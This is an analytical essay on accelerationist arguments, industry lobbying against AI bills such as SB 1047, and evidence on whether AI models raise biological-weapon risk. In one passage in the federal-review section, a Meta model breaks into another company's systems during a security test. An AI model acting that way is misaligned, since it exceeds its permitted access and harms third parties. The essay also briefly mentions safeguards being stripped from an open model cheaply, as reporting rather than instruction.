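Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good in itself or the best protection against harm, and that governments should not slow it down. The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, set out the best-known version of this view in two essays in 2023. He wrote the first in response to what he called a "hysterical freakout" among politicians in Washington, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023).

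In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen considers five common fears about AI and dismisses four, including mass unemployment and AI deciding to kill everyone. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and says there is "no question" that it will help terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI is only mathematics and code, and enforcing a ban would take a police state. He argues that making a biological weapon is already a crime, so governments should enforce existing laws and use AI for defence, including biological defence.

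This is an argument about remedies, and someone with no investments could reasonably make it. It gives little detail on how the police would find an attacker who runs a model at home. It also treats a ban on AI as the main alternative, when a legislature could require much less, such as tests before release.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen mentions pandemics twice, once as a problem that vaccines solved and once as a cause of death that AI could fix. He never considers that someone might use AI to start one. He lists "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation against technology. He writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing AI that would have saved people "is a form of murder".

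The manifesto's best argument is that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called the case that delay could be more dangerous than innovation a powerful one, and regretted that Andreessen went on to list enemies. The argument depends on how long a rule would delay AI's benefits and how large the risk is, and Andreessen estimates neither. Suppose AI will eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a rule delays all of that by six months, so that 500,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. The rule would still be worth having if it cut the chance of a pandemic that killed 50 million people by more than one percentage point, since 1% of 50 million is 500,000. If it delayed only a few models by a few weeks, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

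He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions, while the rest goes to society. This is a good reason not to judge AI's value by its makers' profits. But society can also bear most of the harm, which the manifesto leaves out.

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are Beff Jezos and bayeslord, pseudonymous writers from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. They had already set out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physical claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and spread it. They count life, intelligence and capitalism among these arrangements and conclude that people should help the process along. Their more practical argument is that regulators rely on simple models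 of a chaotic world and so will steer it badly, while competition among many different experiments finds what works.

The *Notes* don't mention weapons or misuse. Their argument from physics is weak, because a process can be natural without being good. Their argument about regulators is more serious and has a long history in economics, but it works best where failures are small, so that bad experiments die out and everyone else learns from them. A pandemic that began with one bad experiment would harm people who had no part in it, possibly before anyone could learn much from it.

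Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that "the market will exhibit caution" because customers avoid unreliable products. The market argument is plausible for a faulty chatbot but fails for biological weapons, where the customer wants the harm and the victims are not customers. Liability fails too, because an attacker could not pay for the damage.

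Verdon's argument about power was stronger. He called the concentration of AI in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks and said that open models not far behind the leading ones would help prevent it. History gives plenty of reasons to fear concentrated power, and a person can fear it without having a financial stake. He also said that he asks people who predict doom to trace each step and give its probability. That is a reasonable demand, and people worried about biology can come closer to meeting it than most, since researchers can test how much a model helps with particular laboratory tasks.

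### Conviction and commercial interest

Verdon also has a start-up, Extropic, which had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He told Fridman that dependence on a few chip suppliers was another dangerous concentration of power and that he was trying to widen the range of possible hardware, so his commercial interests align with his philosophy.

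Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* is more sympathetic and calls accelerationism an overdue corrective to years of gloom. Both could be partly right. Someone who believes AI will transform the world for the better has an obvious reason to start an AI company or invest in one, so the belief may well have come before the financial interest. The interest can still matter later, because it gives them a financial reason not to change their mind.

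Accelerationist doctrine and investors' financial interests sometimes diverge. Verdon told Fridman that he wanted a "separation of AI and state", and Andreessen praises free markets and attacks central planning in his manifesto. Yet Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for Andreessen's firm, ask the government to fund open models, buy them and build computers for people who use them. These requests are closer to what an investor in AI start-ups would want than to what a reader of the manifesto would expect. They aren't hypocritical, though, since economists who like markets often support public funding for things that anyone can use free of charge.

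A person's commercial position doesn't determine their views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he rejects Andreessen's treatment of people who worry about risk as enemies and says optimists should work to reduce the risks.

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows a story about Prohibition in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers profited from the ban. He says that people who receive a salary or grants to spread panic about AI are probably bootleggers, but adds that identifying motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits. At the end he mentions that he and his firm are thrilled to back the engineers building AI, but he does not ask whether his own income should make readers suspicious of him.

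His colleague Martin Casado was more direct in December 2024, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, 2024). Casado admitted that he had been driving the debate over SB 1047 and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

### Fei-Fei Li and SB 1047

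Academics can have investors too. Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the modern AI boom. When she opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune article on August 6, 2024, she already had money from Andreessen Horowitz for a new start-up. Reuters had reported the investment in May, along with one from Radical Ventures, a Canadian fund where she was also a scientific partner. The start-up, World Labs, announced itself in September with $230 million in funding, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

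Li wrote that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee or control, and that its shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models. She argued that universities would suffer most because they depend on open models and have little computing power. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and said she favoured regulating AI in other ways. In making these arguments, she did not claim that AI adds little to biological risk.

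Her point about shutdown was weak by August because the bill's author had narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control, although a16z disputed that reading. Her worry about liability was reasonable, and her concern for universities predated World Labs. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which she co-founded in 2019, had already campaigned for years for public computing resources for researchers.

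The bill posed little direct threat to World Labs. It makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes, and a company with $230 million in total was unlikely to spend over $100 million training one. Li had more at stake in her relationship with investors who cared a great deal about the bill. Her article overlapped with the letter a16z had sent four days earlier, but opponents had been making the same arguments for months, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone influenced her.

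Her later work is some evidence that the investment did not dictate her views on risk. After the veto, Newsom asked her and other experts to advise California on AI policy. According to the report she co-led, published in June 2025, evidence of AI's potential to help novices with biological and other weapons had grown since the draft that March. The report recommended more transparency from developers and whistleblower protections.

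Investors can benefit from an academic's sincere opinion without having shaped it. Ramaswamy and Perault's 2026 paper quotes Li as writing that open-source development is "important in the private sector, but vital to academia". The passage calls her the "Godmother of AI" but doesn't mention that the firm invested in her company. A legislator reading it would take her for an independent source, and would want to know about the investment even if it didn't affect what she wrote.

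## The lobbying campaigns and what they achieved

The largest early fight over these rules was about SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener circulated an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and most of the public campaign against it came after that.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; acts by a poorly supervised model that would be serious crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity.

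A developer had to write a safety plan before training began, test its model before release, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model (one large enough to fall under the bill), so in effect the bill used a marginal-risk test. A developer whose model only repeated what a search engine would find had little to fear from the biological provisions, at least on paper. Other covered models did not count as alternative sources, so a developer could not excuse a small increase in risk by pointing to them. It was less clear how a court would treat a model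 that combined scattered public facts or corrected a user's mistakes.

### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator circulated a letter in which more than 130 start-up founders argued that vague language could "kill California tech". Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Google told legislators California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

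In June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. He wrote that Meta shared the goal of safe development, but that nobody had benchmarks for the tests the bill required and that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as Meta's first public attack on state AI regulation. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group IBM and Meta launched in 2023, objected mainly to the shutdown duty and to liability for what others do with a model. It also predicted that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

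The two investment firms presented themselves as defending small companies against large ones that wanted to use regulation to eliminate competition. Transformer found that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member does not always agree with its trade group. By the time of the veto, Google, Meta and OpenAI openly opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

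Official filings don't show how much the campaign cost, because companies report one total for all the bills they lobby on. Google spent more on state lobbying in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, but it was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay for news (CalMatters, 2025). Amazon reported more than $918,000 for the third quarter, triple the figure a year earlier, and Meta reported nearly $366,000 (CalMatters, 2024). Both faced the same news proposals. The filings are more useful for showing who took part. OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024).

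### The dispute over the text

The most disputed claim about the bill came from Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z. Midha (2024) said on June 19, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities the bill defined. He called this an impossible standard. Such a standard would have been impossible to meet, but the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty". That definition was already in the draft legislators considered on June 18, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

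The draft did impose heavy requirements on developers. To escape most of the duties, a developer had to give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would not come close to having a hazardous capability, even if outside experts trained it further. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The committee's staff agreed that the provision was confusing, and legislators removed the exemption altogether, so the Chamber's members could no longer seek it.

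The staff also conceded much of the open-weight developers' most serious complaint, that they would have to answer for versions of their models that other people had fine-tuned. The staff wrote of guaranteeing the safety of such versions: "It is not clear that this is possible." Legislators later softened this duty but never removed it.

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath and an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie. The investment firm a16z replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that company officers would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how large a catastrophe might be, and might fear prosecution for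 leaving one out. That fear is understandable, but Y Combinator had made a much stronger claim to founders.

The complaint about a "kill switch" had more merit. The AI Alliance wrote that a developer would need to be able to halt its model and every version made from it. Wiener answered that the requirement had never applied to versions outside the developer's control. But the early June draft also covered copies held by operators of large computing clusters, with an exception that the Chamber of Commerce reasonably called difficult to interpret. The committee's replacement listed "a covered model" without specifying whose, and only a later draft added "controlled by a developer".

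Other claims were out of date. Members of Congress told Governor Newsom that the bill forced companies to follow guidance from the federal standards agency, NIST, that did not yet exist. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an attack on a16z's campaign, counts this among many falsehoods. Until June, however, the bill had required developers to implement NIST's guidance; the final version required them only to consider it.

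Lovely also describes how such claims spread. Nancy Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. Newsom could easily have taken these statements for independent judgements.

Lovely calls a16z's claims lies. Legislators amended the bill five times between the start of June and the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, so some opponents had probably read an old draft. That doesn't excuse Midha, because the definition he spoke about was in the bill at the time and the firm he spoke for had plenty of lawyers. But he was wrong about what the bill required, and a person can get that wrong without downplaying the danger of biological weapons.

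### The amendments and the veto

Wiener accepted further changes in August, some of them at Anthropic's request. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, the changes replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a lower and more familiar legal standard, and removed both the threat of perjury and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The AI Alliance had asked for an exemption that developers could use in practice, for duties limited to models under a developer's control, and for specific exceptions for open source. Only the request to limit duties was met, and only in part.

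The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open-source models. He disagreed with people who thought there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

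Brice called a16z's campaign a "winning crusade", and there is some evidence that it mattered. According to Lovely, the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and Midha had attacked fixed computing thresholds before Newsom did. But Newsom had already warned at an event in May against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". His argument about small models also suggests that regulation should cover more of them, while Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". The campaign probably made a veto easier, but nobody outside the governor's office can tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

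### State, federal and European rules in 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for this moratorium, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

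Newsom signed a narrower California bill, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish an account of how they manage these risks and report critical incidents within 15 days. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, and only requires them to explain whether and how they deal with the risks.

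SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53 about as easily as a closed one. A law passed despite the industry's lobbying, but it left out nearly everything that would have burdened open-weight developers more than their closed competitors.

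New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut that maximum to $1 million.

Meta also refused in July 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the most capable models to assess several dangers, including biological weapons. The company said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act, which still applies to Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, as did Mistral, which also publishes weights. Publishing weights therefore does not fully explain Meta's refusal.

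Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases. In Sacramento, Meta spent nearly $5 million and Google more than $3 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, though part of that went toward fighting a bill on children's use of chatbots.

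### Election money

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with at least $100 million. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry. Meta also set up its own super PACs. It launched one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, while California governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign bills that included new transparency rules for AI companies, ArcaMax reported.

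The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Some of these donors were paying for opposite policies, so the total does not measure spending against regulation. The donors include Anthropic, which announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Counting all the donors together makes sense for the Campaign Legal Center because it wants to limit corporate money in politics.

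Advocates of AI safety had spent $48 million on races by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some of the money came from researchers at AI companies, including OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. The $48 million cannot be compared directly with the industry's $180 million, because the $180 million counts gifts to groups, the $48 million counts spending on races, and Anthropic's money may be in both.

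Leading the Future spent less than its opponents expected. It still had more than $31 million at the end of June, and Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. By October the group had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. The number of them who won in November would be a poor measure of its influence, because a group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if it changes no results.

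A large fund can also influence politicians without being spent. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave money to candidates open to regulation, told Curi he was worried that politicians would keep quiet if a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" group might go after them. Neither side's spending was mainly about open-weight models or biology, and a candidate's views on AI regulation may be a poor guide to their position on either.

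### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement alarmed investors, and policymakers in Washington talked about cracking down on Chinese AI. A week later, on July 24, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in publishing an open letter (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on a new X account.

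Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) began with about 25 signatories and had more than 200 by August. The signatories included open-weight developers such as Meta and Mistral, and investors such as a16z and Y Combinator. Many others, such as Uber, DoorDash and Spotify, mainly buy or use AI and would gain from cheaper models. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, also signed. Anthropic did not sign and published a reply.

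The signatories argue that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying to train their own, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to fund shared computers and data and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Some American officials had accused Chinese companies of improperly distilling American models. The signatories accept that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern but want narrow legal remedies for it, and they do not mention China or Moonshot.

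They do admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They say a developer loses control of its weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix weaknesses when models are open. They add that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

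The letter discusses only one kind of misuse, cyberattack, and does not mention biology, disease or weapons. Its main safety argument is much stronger for software, where a defender can often fix a flaw and send the repair to every user within days, and the letter offers no comparable remedy for a pathogen.

The letter's omission of biological risk is a mild case of downplaying. The signatories chose to describe the risks of open weights, and OpenAI had been treating some of its own models as potentially dangerous in biology since the previous summer. A legislator who relied on the letter would think the danger was mostly hacking. There are innocent explanations for the omission, because the immediate dispute was about trade and Chinese models, and more than 200 organisations had to accept the same text.

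### The federal review

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a way for the government to review the most capable models before release. The White House presented the resulting rules to leading AI companies on August 4, and those present agreed to them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review before launch, and that the administration does not plan to publish the rules. People familiar with the process said the rules appeared to leave out open-weight models. The public's only information about this exclusion comes from these unnamed sources.

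During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and changed them. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, so the exclusion would put that version outside the review, even though Meta could never withdraw it once published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a decision to publish weights should not excuse a company from testing.

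MacCarthy writes that the exclusion "seems to have stemmed in part" from a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The timing fits, since the White House meeting came 11 days after the open letter. But MacCarthy's opinion article cites no documents or officials on this point, and it describes the campaign as opposing proposed restrictions on Chinese models. The open letter's signatories did not ask for an exemption from testing, and even praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation".

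The administration also had its own reasons for the exclusion. It had officially favoured open-weight models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and it had little reason to expect Moonshot or DeepSeek to volunteer their unreleased models to American security officials. Lobbying may well have contributed, but the public evidence is little more than the timing and one commentator's inference.

The exclusion may not help the companies that supposedly wanted it. Nolan reports that some people in the industry think it could hurt open-weight developers, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

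## Claims that AI adds little or no biological risk

The signatories of the July 2026 letter did not mention biology. Other people with a stake in open models had gone further. Some said that the dangers regulators worried about were imaginary, some that a model offers little more than a search engine, and some that a lack of laboratory skill, not of knowledge, stops people from making weapons. These claims need separate answers because even if a model could provide more knowledge of virology than any professor has, a novice's lack of laboratory skill might still prevent any harm.

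### The danger is fiction

In a June 2024 interview, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz misstated what SB 1047 would require developers to prove. When the interviewer asked what the biggest threats from language models really were, Midha answered that legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety". He later called those concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical".

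He argued that AI models are neutral tools, like databases. He said they may let criminals work faster and on a larger scale, but that the methods of attack, such as phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, stay the same. He thought it highly unlikely that AI would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, or turn into Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

A neutral tool can still make an attack easier. A person who became able to make a pathogen with AI's help would gain a new method, whereas criminals already knew how to phish before chatbots. Whether AI will go rogue has little to do with whether a person could use it to build a weapon.

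Midha mentioned weapons of mass destruction only as something a rogue AI might make. He did not say whether a person could make one with a model's help, although such weapons came first on the bill's list of harms. On a narrow reading, he made no claim about biological misuse. But he was explaining the bill to founders and urging them to oppose it, and a founder who had not read the bill would have concluded that everything it was meant to prevent was fiction.

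Midha could fairly have called the danger unproven in June 2024, because nobody had shown that a model helped people make biological weapons and the published trials had found no clear benefit. But "non-existent" was already an overstatement. Anthropic had forecast that the risk could materialise within two or three years, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order had singled out models that might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts. Even Midha's colleague Marc Andreessen had accepted, a year before Midha's statement, that AI would help terrorists.

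Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar-sounding statements about a different risk, that of AI acting on its own. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he dismissed the idea with an obscenity, as Ha reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’* (2024). He had earlier tweeted that before worrying about controlling superintelligent AI, people needed "the beginning of a hint" of a design for something smarter than a house cat. A person can agree with both remarks and still worry about what terrorists might do with AI that is far from superintelligent.

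In March 2024, LeCun also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In that remark, he did not deny that other dangers exist.

LeCun addressed criminals and terrorists in December 2023. He told Wired that to exploit open models they would need 2,000 specialised chips "somewhere that nobody can detect", as well as money and talent (Business Insider repeated the remark). Two thousand chips is a reasonable number for training a large model, but far more than anyone needs to run or adjust a published one. Two months earlier, researchers had reported removing the safeguards from one of Meta's own models for less than $200. The US telecommunications agency NTIA later cited this result in the *Public Safety* chapter of its report on open weights. LeCun may have been thinking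 of criminals who wanted to build a rival system. As a claim about people misusing published models, his statement was already wrong, though the models of that time were too weak for the error to matter much for biology.

### A search engine would do as well

Mark Zuckerberg published an essay defending open-source AI in July 2024, on the day Meta released its largest open model to date. He wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they already could with what a quick search turns up. He was writing about harm in general and did not mention biology.

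Zuckerberg said only that the training data was public. He didn't say whether a model adds anything beyond what a search engine provides, but many readers took him to mean that it doesn't. *Meta unleashes its Llama*, a reply to his essay in the technology newsletter Platformer, interpreted him as suggesting that AI could do few harms that people couldn't already find through Google, and accepted the argument as sound enough "today".

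A model trained only on public data could still add biological risk. Nearly everything in a chemistry degree is in the library, but students learn faster with a tutor who can gather the relevant pages, explain them and notice mistakes. A model might do the same for someone with bad intentions. To find out, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine.

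Four months before Zuckerberg made this comparison, academics writing for Stanford HAI (2024) had asked NTIA to judge open models against closed models or "preexisting technologies like search engines", so he did not invent it to suit Meta. A baseline of search engines alone is also harder for Meta to meet than one that includes closed models. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, by writers with no models to sell, similarly held that much, "if not all", of the relevant information was already available to anyone good at searching, though it also stressed how uncertain AI's effect was.

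The trials available in July 2024 mostly supported these claims. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had asked 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the web and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists the result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

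OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 30-expert trial of its Claude 3 model that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Small trials can miss real effects. A trial with 15 teams, about half of them using a model, has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it is around 1.5 standard deviations or more. A benefit of that size would lift an average team above more than nine in ten of the teams working without a model. OpenAI's trial was larger, and its results leaned slightly towards a benefit. The evidence in mid-2024 suggested that models gave little help, or none that anyone had measured. The claim in Zuckerberg's essay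 was consistent with that evidence and reasonable when he made it.

### What NTIA concluded

Biden's order had also told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. The department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Meta (2024) answered the agency's questions in more than 40 pages. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) introduced the company as one of only a handful to have released both leading closed models and open ones. Google therefore had commercial interests on both sides. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the government not to restrict open models, arguing that restrictions would not reduce the risk and would make America less competitive. Its argument could be right even if the biological risk were large.

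NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published a week after Zuckerberg's essay, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

Two passages on weapons in the NTIA report are inconsistent. In the first, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how much weapons-related information open models provide compared with closed models and search engines, and it cited the RAND study. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over what was on the internet. The only footnote to that sentence gives a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure system AlphaFold. The RAND study could support the first statement, but a study of 15 teams could not establish that no model offered any uplift. NTIA, which does not sell models, therefore also overstated the case,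 though only in one sentence of a long and mostly careful report.

The agency was more cautious about future models, warning that those trained on specialised data, or much better at multi-step reasoning, might pose a risk. It also pointed out that information might not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, because somebody still has to produce the pathogen.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, for example by restricting access to its weights. It also wanted the government to compel audits where appropriate and set criteria for which models should be tested before release. It advised officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones, because a restriction works best before the capability is public.

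NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this. It also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence, which might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model. It wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, measuring their marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024)).

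The agency's publicity was more favorable to open models than its report was. NTIA's (2024) press release was headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and described the recommendations as "embracing openness", though it mentioned monitoring in the same sentence. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, contrasted the report's "more balanced view" with the previous year's "strong narrative about risk", as O'Brien reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (2024).

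### Andreessen Horowitz's summary of the report

In Andreessen Horowitz's April 2026 policy paper, Ramaswamy and Perault present the NTIA report as the moment when opinion turned in favour of open models. They write that the comments and evidence NTIA received suggested that the marginal risks "were not nearly so great" as Biden's order had implied and were in many cases speculative. They say the report "rebutted and questioned" claims that open models are risky, and that it advised officials to monitor them without restricting them.

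Some of this is accurate. They quote the report correctly on the benefits of openness, and NTIA did advise against restrictions at the time. The law firm Akin Gump, which had no obvious reason to slant its account, also told clients that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" (*NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024).

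"Questioned" is also fair, but "rebutted" is not. The report comes closest to rebutting the biological risk in the one unsupported sentence about the models of 2024. NTIA's main finding was that nobody knew how large the marginal risks were, which is different from finding them small. Ramaswamy and Perault's account of the conclusion also omits that NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting future models and, where appropriate, to compel audits. Those are probably the recommendations that a venture firm opposed to regulating how developers build models would like least. Later in the paper, Ramaswamy and Perault write more accurately that the report advised against restrictions "in the short term".

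The report's age matters more than the wording. It was 21 months old by April 2026, and it had warned that it offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. After describing it, Ramaswamy and Perault move on to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the Trump administration's support for open models, without discussing what researchers had since learnt about biology. A legislator reading the passage would think that the government had looked into the risk and found little. This omission downplays the risk, and it is more serious than anything in Zuckerberg's essay because much more evidence was available.

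### What researchers found after 2024

NTIA's report had named better reasoning as a warning sign. In September 2024, about six weeks after the report came out, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks the sort of practical troubleshooting questions that come up in a virology laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. The test measures what a model knows, but not whether an untrained person could extract and use that knowledge.

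Anthropic ran trials that came closer to answering this. It asked people to plan how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon, and compared those who had a model with those who had only the internet, which Anthropic calls the most easily accessible alternative. According to the 2026 comparison of uplift studies, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Trials like these often had only eight to ten participants, and Anthropic was testing its own products. The results still contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

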